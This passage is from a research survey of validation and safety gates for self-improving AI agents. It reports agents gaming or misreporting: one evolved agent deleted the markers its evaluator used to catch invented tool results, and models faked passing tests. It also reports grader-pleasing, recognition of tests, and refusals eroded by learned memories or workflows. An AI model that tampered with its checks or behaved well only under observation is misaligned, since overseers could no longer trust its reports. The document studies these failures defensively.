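2. that the new version belong to a family of possible versions that someone fixed before looking at the validation set, and whose capacity is limited.

Capacity measures how many different patterns of answers a family can produce. The second condition makes reuse safe because the bound ε on measurement error has to hold for every member of the family at once. It therefore doesn't matter in what order the agent tries the members or whether it learns from earlier scores.

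If the agent may only choose among 1,000 versions written down in advance, 10,000 independent test cases are enough to measure every version's failure rate to within 2.3 points, with 95% confidence for all of them together. The agent can then consult the same cases as often as it likes. But if it may add any 100 tokens to a skill, from a vocabulary of 50,000, the same precision by the same method takes about a million cases. Self-improving agents are useful largely because they can write things that nobody listed, but this freedom is also why the guarantee requires so many more test cases.

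Wang and colleagues also prove that without a limit on capacity, no guarantee can hold for every possible source of data. This is a worst-case result. Large neural networks often do well on new data even though their capacity is far too high for such guarantees, and an agent with an open-ended skill library may too. The proof shows only that a good validation score isn't enough to establish that the agent will do well on new data.

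The margin τ also limits the number of promotions. If the agent fails 20% of the time, the best version in the family fails 5% of the time, and each promotion must lower the failure rate by at least one percentage point, there can be at most 15 promotions. All of this holds only if the gate stays fixed or any change to it passes an equally strict check.

### An impossibility argument about safety gates

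The gates discussed so far test whether a candidate is better, but a gate may also have to test whether it is safe. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) argues that a large class of these safety gates must eventually either let something dangerous through or stop the agent from improving.

Let aₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and tₙ the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Two conditions seem reasonable for an agent that keeps improving indefinitely:

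a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is finite

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite

The first leaves a real chance that the gate never passes an unsafe change. The second rules out a gate that is safe only because it rejects nearly every change.

The argument concerns gates that look at some features of a change and classify it as safe or unsafe. If safe and unsafe changes can look alike, the set of changes that the gate accepts contains some of both. To lower aₙ, the gate has to shrink that set, and this removes safe changes as well. A standard inequality makes the link precise:

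tₙ ≤ C × aₙ^β, with β between 0 and 1

The constants depend on how much the two kinds of change overlap. If β is 2/3 and the gate lowers aₙ in proportion to 1/n², then tₙ can be at most proportional to 1/n^(4/3). Those terms have a finite sum, so the expected number of accepted improvements is finite and the agent eventually stops changing.

The proof assumes that unsafe changes are possible wherever the gate encounters safe ones, and that the mix of changes and the overlap between safe and unsafe ones stay constant over time. It also assumes that changes are continuous, as with adjustments to weights, so the theorem may not apply directly to a skill file, which is discrete text. Finally, the risk must fall at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that a gate may be able to meet both conditions under slower schedules such as 1/(n ln² n).

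A second result covers any schedule over a limited number of changes. It depends on the *separation*, the distance, in standard deviations, between the gate's average scores for safe and unsafe changes. For 500 changes, a total risk of 1 means that one would get through on average if all were unsafe. At that risk, if all 500 were safe, the best possible gate would accept about 4 of them at a separation of 0.5 and about 95 at a separation of 2.

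These numbers are low because the evidence for each change is fixed, but a gate that runs tests can collect more. Averaging independent results increases the separation with the square root of their number, so 64 times as many results would raise it from 0.5 to 4. By the same formula, the gate would then let through about 435 of the 500. Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for their own gate, in which acceptances eventually stop if the evidence per test is bounded in a certain way, but note that increasing the evidence can remove the limit. Neither result shows that every safe agent must eventually stop improving. A gate whose tests grow over time may escape both limits, though it would need increasing resources.

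The companion experiments add little support. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested whether 18 classifiers could spot unsafe changes to a 240-parameter controller that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. All 18 failed the two conditions. One, a network retrained every 50 steps, refused everything after step 42. But most ran at a fixed threshold with a constant error rate, which adds up to infinity however small it is. In a related test with artificial data, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and counted as a failure for the same reason. The experiments do show that these classifiers were poor, since many accepted unsafe changes nearly as often as safe ones.

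### Formal verification as a way out

Scrivens proposes replacing the classifier with a proof. Start from a version θ₀ that has passed a full safety check with some room to spare, such as a robot that stays at least a distance m from every obstacle. Suppose also that a change of size x in the parameters can never move the robot's path by more than L × x. Then every version within a distance

r = m / L

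of θ₀ is safe on the routes that the full check covered. The gate only has to measure how far the parameters have moved, and it makes no errors as long as m and L are right. When the agent reaches the edge of this safe region, it runs the full check again and starts a new region from there.

This works, but it is still a kind of classification. Safe changes occur in the safe region and unsafe ones don't, which contradicts the overlap that the impossibility proof assumes. A classifier given m, L and the distance from θ₀ could draw the same boundary. The method avoids the theorem by using extra knowledge about the system, and Scrivens lists changes restricted to a verified region among the cases that the theorem doesn't cover.

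The regions are also very small. For the 240-parameter controller, the verifier correctly accepted all 500 changes, but these were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers had judged. At the classifiers' scale, it would have accepted fewer than one in a million. Even so, the controller's performance rose by about 10% over ten successive regions. The largest network for which Scrivens could prove a value of L had 17,408 parameters, with a safe radius of 0.00003. In the other cases L is an estimate, and it can be too low. On a task where a robot arm had to avoid obstacles, the verifier wrongly accepted six of 400 changes in one of five repetitions.

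The safety property was weak in the language-model experiments. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, "safe" meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. Scrivens then fine-tuned a model with 7.6 billion parameters for 200 steps. The verifier approved 158 steps by distance alone, and the other 42 passed a full check with ten hostile prompts. In a second run, the full check used 50 prompts and rejected 20 of the 49 versions it tested, and the final model also failed the check. The verifier approved the other 151 steps by distance alone. Scrivens counts the 7,550 prompt evaluations this saved as a benefit, but without them the experiment can't show whether those steps would have passed.

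The method seems unlikely to carry over to a refund skill. Adding the word "not" to an instruction is a tiny edit that can reverse the policy, so no useful L links the size of a change in the text to a change in behavior. Proof is more promising for the code around the agent. If the spending limit is in the payment program, outside the harness, a proof that no payment can exceed it holds for every skill the agent writes. The proof doesn't show that any of the payments below the limit are correct.

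## Changes that pass the tests without making the agent better

Enough test runs can show that a candidate's score is really higher, but not why. A refund agent could score better on a simulated business for four reasons that have little to do with handling refunds better. Its new skill may contain the answers to particular test cases. The agent may rely on a pattern found throughout the simulation, such as order numbers that start with 9 whenever a claim is valid. It may make five attempts at each case, which the current version could have done too. Or it may have changed the records the evaluator uses to compute the score.

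### Memorized tasks

In harness evolution, a model repeatedly rewrites an agent's harness, and a program runs each version on a set of tasks and keeps the best one. Several studies reported the final score on the same tasks that had guided the search. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used separate tasks for the search and the final test. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 that an agent completes through a computer's command line. An existing method called AHE rewrote the harness using 45 training tasks, the version to keep was chosen using 10 validation tasks, and the other 34 were used only for the final test. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved.

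| Model | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 |

There was no significant gain, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the edits fitted the training tasks too closely. But the experiment is small. Each model attempted the 34 tasks twice, so a single result moves its score by about 1.5 points, and a real gain of three points could easily go unnoticed. The improvement was also small to begin with. When the researchers searched and tested on all 89 tasks, the selected harness raised the average only from 67.6% to 69.7%.

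Held-out tasks expose memorized answers, but they are much less useful if they contain the same accidental patterns as the tasks that guided the search.

### Extra attempts counted as improvement

A search that tries five harnesses also gives the agent five attempts at every task. To separate the effect of changing the harness from the effect of extra attempts, Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave simpler methods the same budget. In parallel sampling, the agent attempts a task five times with the original harness and one answer is chosen. In sequential refinement, each attempt starts from a summary of the previous one. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models. In the last column, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed its tests.

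| Method | No tests available | Tests available, best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |

A single attempt with the original harness solved about 68%. With tests available, the five evolved harnesses together solved 79.0%, but the best one solved 69.7% on its own, so most of the apparent gain came from making more attempts.

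Giving each method an equal budget is a fair way to judge a search method, but it doesn't settle which one an operator should use. The operator pays to evolve a harness only once, while parallel sampling costs five times as much on every task. A live refund agent also has no test to identify the right answer, so it can't get the results in the last column. It could draft five decisions and choose one, as in the first column, as long as none of the drafts pays out money.

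The same researchers found one setting where rewriting the harness clearly beat extra attempts, a set of games called ARC-AGI-3 whose rules the player has to discover. With a budget of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could rewrite its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write skills and tools. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. But the agent adapted its harness to each game while playing it, and the researchers counted the best score it reached in that game. This is good evidence for adapting during one long task, but weak evidence that a change made after one customer's complaint helps the next customer.

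### Shortcuts that a whole benchmark shares

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide a gain into parts by testing two additional versions. The first is the original harness, scaled up to use as much computation as the evolved one. The second is the evolved harness with every detected shortcut removed. If S is the score, then

extra computation = S(original, scaled up) − S(original)

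overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved, shortcuts removed)

remainder = S(evolved, shortcuts removed) − S(original, scaled up)

and the three add up to the whole gain. Ding and colleagues tried 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, 21 of which showed a significant gain on the search tasks. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, which leaves 32% that might carry over to other tasks. Extra computation mattered most on CREATE, a test of creativity that rewards a large and varied set of answers. There, the scaled-up original harness recovered 49% of the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5, and for one Qwen model it did better than the evolved harness.

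Held-out tasks can mislead when they share a flaw with the search tasks, as they did in LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions on research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. Whenever this option appeared, it was the right answer. All three search methods found the pattern. One produced code that looked for the sentence, another produced a skill that made the option the default choice, and the third produced an instruction to pick it without solving the problem. The held-out questions followed the same pattern. With its evolved harness, the smallest model correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained the option, but only 22 of the other 71. A gate based only on the total score would have counted this as 60% on questions the search had never used.

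On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the harness for the same model grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every search task without calling the model. The code listed where tomatoes and soap are usually found and contained fixed recipes, such as cooling things in the fridge. It also scored nearly perfectly on held-out tasks, even though the researchers had excluded several kinds of chore from the search. They suspect that Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the harness, already knew the benchmark.

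Whether such code is a shortcut depends on the live job. If the job consisted of those chores in those rooms, a program that did them without a model would be reliable and cheap to run. A fixed $5 cancellation fee in a refund skill is also hard-coded, but it is correct. Ding and colleagues leave the decision to an AI analyst whose proposals a person reviews, so the 54% partly reflects their judgment. It is also a minimum, because the analyst can remove only the shortcuts it finds. The remainder may also fail to carry over to new tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software faults used in the experiments on randomness, the analyst found no shortcuts and no extra computation behind the gains of two models, yet both did worse on held-out tasks with the evolved harness than with the original.

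Choosing among the versions by their validation scores improved the held-out result in 10 of 16 cases and lowered it in the other six.

### Changing how the test presents its tasks

If new questions share an accidental pattern with the old ones, another approach is to keep the questions and change the pattern. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called CHASE. In one test, OfficeQA, an agent answers questions from US Treasury documents. A statement of units, such as "in thousands of dollars", comes directly before a table 95.2% of the time, so a harness can do well by looking only there, even on new questions about the same documents.

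In each round of CHASE, one model edits the harness. A second model, the challenger, then looks for a change in how the benchmark presents its tasks, such as a different file layout or format for search results, that would wipe out the improvement. Automatic checks confirm that the questions, answers and evidence stay the same. If the loss also shows up on new tasks, CHASE stores the altered benchmark, and later versions of the harness have to keep their gains on it too. The measure is

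lost gain = (evolved − original in the usual format) − (evolved − original in the altered format)

Comparing gains is important because an altered format may make the tasks harder for both versions.

In the first round on OfficeQA, the edited harness scored 8.2 points above the original, but 5.1 points below it when the challenger changed the format of the search results. CHASE rejected that harness and every candidate in the second round, then accepted one in the third with a smaller gain of 4.1 points. The contrast was larger on Syn-Ledger, an artificial set of accounting tasks with known shortcuts. HarnessEvolve, a competing method that validates its edits on held-out tasks, gained 11.7 points in the usual format but only 3.0 once the researchers had removed the shortcuts. CHASE gained 5.3 points in the usual format and 23.1 without the shortcuts, so a gate that tested only the usual format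 would have chosen the wrong harness.

Some of CHASE's advantage in the altered formats is expected, because it selects harnesses that survive such changes. A set of 90 OfficeQA questions that played no part in the search is a more independent test. CHASE scored 30.4% on it, the original harness 27.0% and HarnessEvolve 24.1%. CHASE's lead over the original harness is only three questions, so it may be due to chance.

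Changing the format can't expose every shortcut. The challenger may miss a change that would reveal one, and because each question's content must stay the same, the revealing option in LiveMath would probably remain. For the refund agent, a team could assign new order numbers, change customers' names and rearrange the fields in the database's replies. If the candidate's advantage then disappears, it came from the simulation's formatting.

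### Edits that do carry over

Some evolved harnesses have done better on new tasks. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for the search and kept the other 450 for testing. Their system, HarnessCompass, rejects any edit that names a particular task, test or piece of the code under repair, and any rule triggered by words that occur only in certain tasks. An edit has to state a general principle and when it applies. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved as each part of the system was added, with AHE for comparison.

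| Harness | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0 | 51.6 |
| AHE | 63.0 | 54.7 |
| HarnessCompass, ban on task-specific edits only | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| With the agent's own reports of difficulties | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| With separate editing of code and guidance, then a merge | 66.0 | 60.4 |

The final gain of 8.8 points equals about 40 more tasks out of 450. In the fourth row, adding the agent's reports raised the search score by four points but lowered the held-out score by 2.6, so it is risky to rely on the search score alone.

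These results conflict with the Terminal-Bench study less than they seem to. AHE's gain of 3.1 points on the 450 tasks would amount to one task out of 34, too little for the smaller test to detect. The larger gain probably comes largely from the restrictions on edits, which account for most of it in the table. The reasoning settings also differed, with Wang, Zhu and colleagues using extended reasoning and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues turning it off. A harness that makes an agent run tests and check its edits may help less if the model would have done so anyway.

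The evidence for HarnessCompass also has gaps. The study did not compare it with the original harness at an equal computing budget, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. The held-out tasks come from the same twelve software projects as the search tasks, and nearly half are from one project, Django. The harness did help a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose held-out score rose from 70.2% to 73.6%. But when Zhu and colleagues applied their own implementation of the method to OfficeQA, it scored 64.0%, compared with 68.0% for the original harness. Banning task-specific edits seems a sensible default, but the result still needs testing on the work the agent will do.

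### Tampering with the measure

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that edits its own Python code and tests each new version. Versions that still work join an archive, and later versions descend from them. The system relies on test scores rather than the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment that used the system to correct a fault in an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. It once reported six passing tests that it had never run. To detect this, the harness put special markers in its record of each real tool call. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call, and the evaluator lowered the score. Each version attempted three tasks, each worth up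 to 2 points, and its final score was the average.

Over 150 rounds, one version scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as keeping better records of tool use and removing invented results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The evaluator therefore had nothing to detect, and the model could go on inventing results.

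The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they saw this kind of cheating more often when the code was visible. But the hidden evaluator still depended on records that the agent's own code produced. Those records should have been in the protected layer. In tests of a refund agent, the evaluator should count payments in the simulator's ledger and ignore the agent's own log.

A team can also have a model read every change for signs of tampering. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) tested this by planting bad edits in real harness changes. A typical bad edit is two lines that replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before saving it. GPT-5.6 Sol located 86.7% of the planted bad edits and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits planted for comparison. GPT-5.6 Luna located 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%, at about 3%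 of Sol's cost.

They then used Luna to audit the published records of five systems. It flagged at least one edit in 18% to 85% of rounds across the five, and in 63% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some of these flags are surely false alarms. If a change contains ten harmless edits and Luna wrongly flags each one 6.3% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 48%. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, because the researchers made the harmless edits in their test resemble tampering. The definition is also broad, and covers faults such as crediting a result to the wrong version.

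The persistence of flagged edits matters more for a gate. In the two systems with the longest runs, edits flagged in the first ten rounds were still in the final agents 80 to 100 rounds later. Comparing a candidate with the current version can't reveal a fault that both inherited, so an audit also has to cover the code that neither version changed.

### Models that learn to please the grader

A model can learn to pursue a high score without tampering with the evaluator. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do the job, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two behave the same as long as the grader rewards good work, so test scores alone can't distinguish them.

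*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) tested whether a model follows its grader or its developer by changing what the model believed each of them wanted. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. Both copies then had to choose, in a coding task, between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. A large difference between their choices means that the model follows the grader.

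The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Tests with harmless coding style choices also showed a rising tendency to side with the grader, though its strength varied from test to test. To check the method, the researchers trained three other models to please a known party, such as users or the grader. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

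These versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the invented documents may have influenced the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about candidates produced by further training. If the grader in a refund simulation gives credit for a polite promise without checking the payment, more training could produce an agent that makes more promises. Its score would rise both in training and at any gate that used the same grader.

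### When a candidate recognizes the test

Models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it realizes that a simulated action has no consequences.

The effect on a gate depends on whether the two versions recognize tests equally often. If v is the share of test cases that an agent recognizes, then

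measured failure rate = (1 − v) × rate on unrecognized cases + v × rate on recognized cases

Suppose both versions of the refund agent mishandle 10% of the cases they take to be real and 2% of those they recognize as tests. If each recognizes 20% of the test cases, both fail 8.4% of the time, and the gate correctly shows no difference between them, although it underestimates the live failure rate. If the candidate instead recognizes 60%, its measured failure rate falls to 5.2%. It appears 3.2 points better but will treat real customers the same as before. Running more tests would only make the false gain look more certain.

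Such a shift is plausible. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against covert misbehavior reduced that behavior but also made models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing the test. A harness can produce the same effect even if the model is unaware that it is being tested. If every simulated customer has an account number in the same range, one line in a skill can make the agent treat those customers differently.

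Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it safer, since an obvious hazard could prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

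The simplest way to check whether an agent recognizes a test is to read its traces, and a team can compare how often each version mentions one. But a model may recognize a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that developers usually report only the cases that appear in the written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Most companies that build on someone else's model can't inspect its internal activity.

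Developers can build tests from real requests, with the personal details replaced, so that the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested. If the candidate still mentions tests much more often than the current version does, its higher score is weak grounds for promotion. A trial on live traffic, like the one the food-delivery gate requires, is a more direct check because the customers are real. Even in a live trial, an agent that has learned to please a grader may behave well only where it expects monitoring.

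## Safety and security failures that task tests miss

A candidate can improve on every task in a gate's test set and still be more dangerous than the current version. Most test cases for a refund agent involve customer complaints, and few include requests the agent should refuse, such as a request for another customer's address. If a new skill makes the agent more willing to give out addresses, the agent's score for handling complaints stays the same. Li finds that benchmarks for skill libraries that change over time still under-report such risks.

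Shao and colleagues use the term *misevolution* for self-improvement that takes an agent in an unintended and harmful direction, even if nobody attacks it. They looked for it in memory, weights, tools and workflow, and found it in all four.

### Memory that weakens refusals

Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past runs and reads them before new tasks, using Qwen3-Coder-480B as its model. The agent first worked for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code from the RedCode-Gen safety benchmark, first without the stored strategies and then with them. The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

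| | Without stored strategies | With stored strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The agent refused 159 of the 160 requests before learning and 87 afterward, while successful attacks rose from one to 33. The other 40 answers after learning were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The agent had learned only from repairing software, and a gate that tested only software repair would have missed the change.

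The experiment covers a single model, and it doesn't show which feature of the strategies made the agent less safe. Advice to keep going until the code works might weaken refusals directly, or any long block of programming advice might make a harmful request look like one more programming job. Testing unrelated coding advice of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, the refusal rate recovered only to 66.9%, and attacks still succeeded 13.1% of the time.

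An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and ratings, then a new request for which the well-rated action was wrong. One example is the service agent that offers unrequested refunds. In another, a user had been shot, and a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

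The seven models in this test, which included GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average when they had the history, and never without it. Telling them not to treat memories as rules lowered the figure to 51.4%. Every history contained a deliberate trap, so these figures show how easily a model can be misled but don't estimate how often this happens in live service.

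In a longer simulation, a service agent using Qwen2.5-72B dealt with customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it every ten rounds. It behaved safely through round 50, but its safety had collapsed by round 60. Between those two tests, according to the logs, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, so a single conversation may have been enough to cause the collapse. This is a particular danger for agents whose memory changes during live work.

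### Weights, tools and workflows

Safety declined more gradually when models trained themselves. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. All the Qwen2.5 models that Shao and colleagues tested were less safe after this training, and safety fell gradually over a 200-step run measured every ten steps. A model can lose safety this way even if the problems it invents contain nothing harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before Absolute Zero. After training, SEAgent, a separate system that operates a computer, carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

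For tools, the researchers used 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, while the second was similar but needed more care. Across eight models, the agent handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In nearly half of these failures, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check when using it. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. A gate that inspected only the tool's code could have approved it for its original purpose.

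The workflow result is the least intuitive. Shao and colleagues used an existing optimizer, AFlow, to improve a coding agent's workflow on ordinary programming problems. The winning version generated three answers and combined them or picked the best. On requests for malicious code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Nothing in the new workflow looked harmful, but the selection step tended to prefer detailed answers, and an answer that complies is usually more detailed than a refusal. If the three attempts were independent and the selection step took any answer over a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did:

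0.363³ = 0.048

This is close to the observed 5.6%. Extra attempts can make an agent more capable, but they also give a harmful request more chances to succeed.

### Results with newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory test on 11 newer models. For five of them, the table shows the percentage of unsafe responses without and with the misleading history.

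| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Kimi K2 | 60 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 40 |

There were 40 cases, about ten per field, so one case changes a field's score by about 10 points. Still, ten of the 11 models gave unsafe answers in at least 90% of the service cases, which include the refund shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results show that the problem isn't inevitable, but it still reused tools unsafely in 40% of the tool tests and adopted outside code with hidden malicious parts in 86.2% of cases.

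Reminders to be careful had very uneven effects. With a reminder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the malicious code in only 3.1% of cases, while Seed-OSS-36B stayed at 89%. A reminder about memory cut GPT-5.2's unsafe sales answers from 100% to zero, but all its service answers remained unsafe. Newer versions of most of these models now exist, so the individual scores matter less than how widely they vary. An operator has to test a safeguard on the model it uses, and again after changing models.

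Liu, Yu and colleagues also let OpenClaw agents rewrite their own instruction files during 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They concluded that the rewriting may not have made the agents easier to attack.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* tested whether harm carries over from one session to the next. Agents alternated between malicious tasks and related harmless ones, saving skills as they went, and then did three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm during the harmless tasks in the new session. Learning improved ordinary work in 15 combinations but increased harm on the malicious tasks in 17, so an operator who chose a method by its task score could easily have chosen a harmful one. A countermeasure cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0% while keeping performance on harmless tasks during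 learning within 0.4 points of its original level.

### Making safety a condition of acceptance

The obvious remedy is a gate that measures safety as well as task success. Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, apply one to an agent's safety rules, which their system rewrites after studying failed runs. It accepts a candidate only if

safety(candidate) > safety(current version)

utility(candidate) ≥ utility(current version)

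Before these tests, a separate check rejects edits that take away abilities without good reason or that seem designed to please the evaluator.

SHE evolved its rules over 20 rounds on 15 tasks. The agent attempted each task twice without an attack and twice under each of five kinds of attack. The final evaluation used 185 other, held-out tasks. The agent's model was DeepSeek V3.2. All figures in the table are percentages. The last row comes from AgentHarm, a benchmark that was not used to evolve the rules.

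| | No protection | Starting rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 34.6 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| Tasks completed under attack | 38.7 | 33.5 | 47.6 |
| Unsafe behavior without an attack | 42.9 | 25.7 | 19.8 |
| Harm score on AgentHarm | 51.9 | 19.8 | 9.8 |

Most of the drop in successful attacks came from the starting rules, before any evolution. Those rules had also made the agent less useful, but evolution more than made up for that. GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and judged the runs, which weakens the main results. AgentHarm had a different judge, so its result is better evidence that the improvement is real.

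A safety score can also be wrong about what is safe. In one case, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app to a phone. The test counted installing an app as unsafe, so SHE learned to recommend apps and leave installation to the user. That may be sensible for a phone, but the agent no longer does what the user asked. A refund agent with a similar rule might explain the refund policy without issuing any refunds.

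For a refund skill, the two conditions should be reversed, requiring a strict gain in task performance and allowing no loss in safety. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Its system changes one component at a time and runs both versions on the same tasks. The candidate's overall score, which covers both task success and safety, must rise by a minimum amount. A separate check then rejects any candidate that is worse on safety, on ordinary tasks or in how cleanly it carries out its steps. Without this check, a large gain in completed tasks could offset a loss of safety. The system reduced harm in tests with a small model, but it also retrained the model, so the results don't show how much the gate contributed.

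### Two safe changes that are unsafe together

Even a gate that checks every change for safety can miss harm that arises only when two changes combine. Suppose anyone in an agent's "authorized" group may use any account on its list of bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, which is harmless while the list contains no account he shouldn't use. A memory update then adds such an account to the list, which would be harmless if Bob were outside the group. Once both updates are live, Bob can use that account.

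Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, tested whether separately evolved updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools can be safe alone but unsafe together. The updates came from existing self-improvement methods, not from an attacker. For each request, the researchers used Qwen3-32B to run the original agent, the agent with each update alone, and the agent with both. A pair of updates was eligible only if the original agent and both single-update versions behaved safely, and both single-update versions could still do the task.

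| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

They also tested groups of three updates on two of the benchmarks. In 15 of 138 eligible groups on AgentDojo and three of 578 on Agent Security Bench, the agent was unsafe with all three but safe with every smaller combination. A gate that checked every pair would have approved those 18 groups.

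These rates don't show how common the problem is in live agents. All the AgentDojo cases are variants of one banking task, a refund calculation, and use the same evolved tool. Chance may also explain some of the failures, since an agent that misbehaves at random in 1.5% of runs could pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. The researchers reduced this risk by checking the tool calls and other records for evidence that the harm depended on both updates. Running each version several times would reduce it further.

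The number of combinations grows quickly. If an agent has n items in each of three parts, such as memory, instructions and tools, the combinations that draw on at least two of the parts number

3n² + n³

An agent with ten items in each part has 1,300 possible combinations of items from different parts, and an agent with 20 in each has 9,200. Adding one item to the larger agent creates 440 new combinations (20² + 2 × 20). These counts exclude combinations within a single part, such as two memory entries that cause harm only together.

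Testing the whole agent after each update removes the need to list the combinations, because all the old and new items are present. But a test reveals a dangerous combination only if the agent uses those items together. If none of the test customers is Bob, the agent may never reach the bank account.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore move part of the check into the live runtime. Their monitor keeps a map of items that might affect one another. When an update adds an item, the monitor searches only the nearby part of the map for possible links, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. During a run, the monitor tracks which items are in use. When every item in a linked group is active in the same decision, the monitor checks the agent's next action and can block it.

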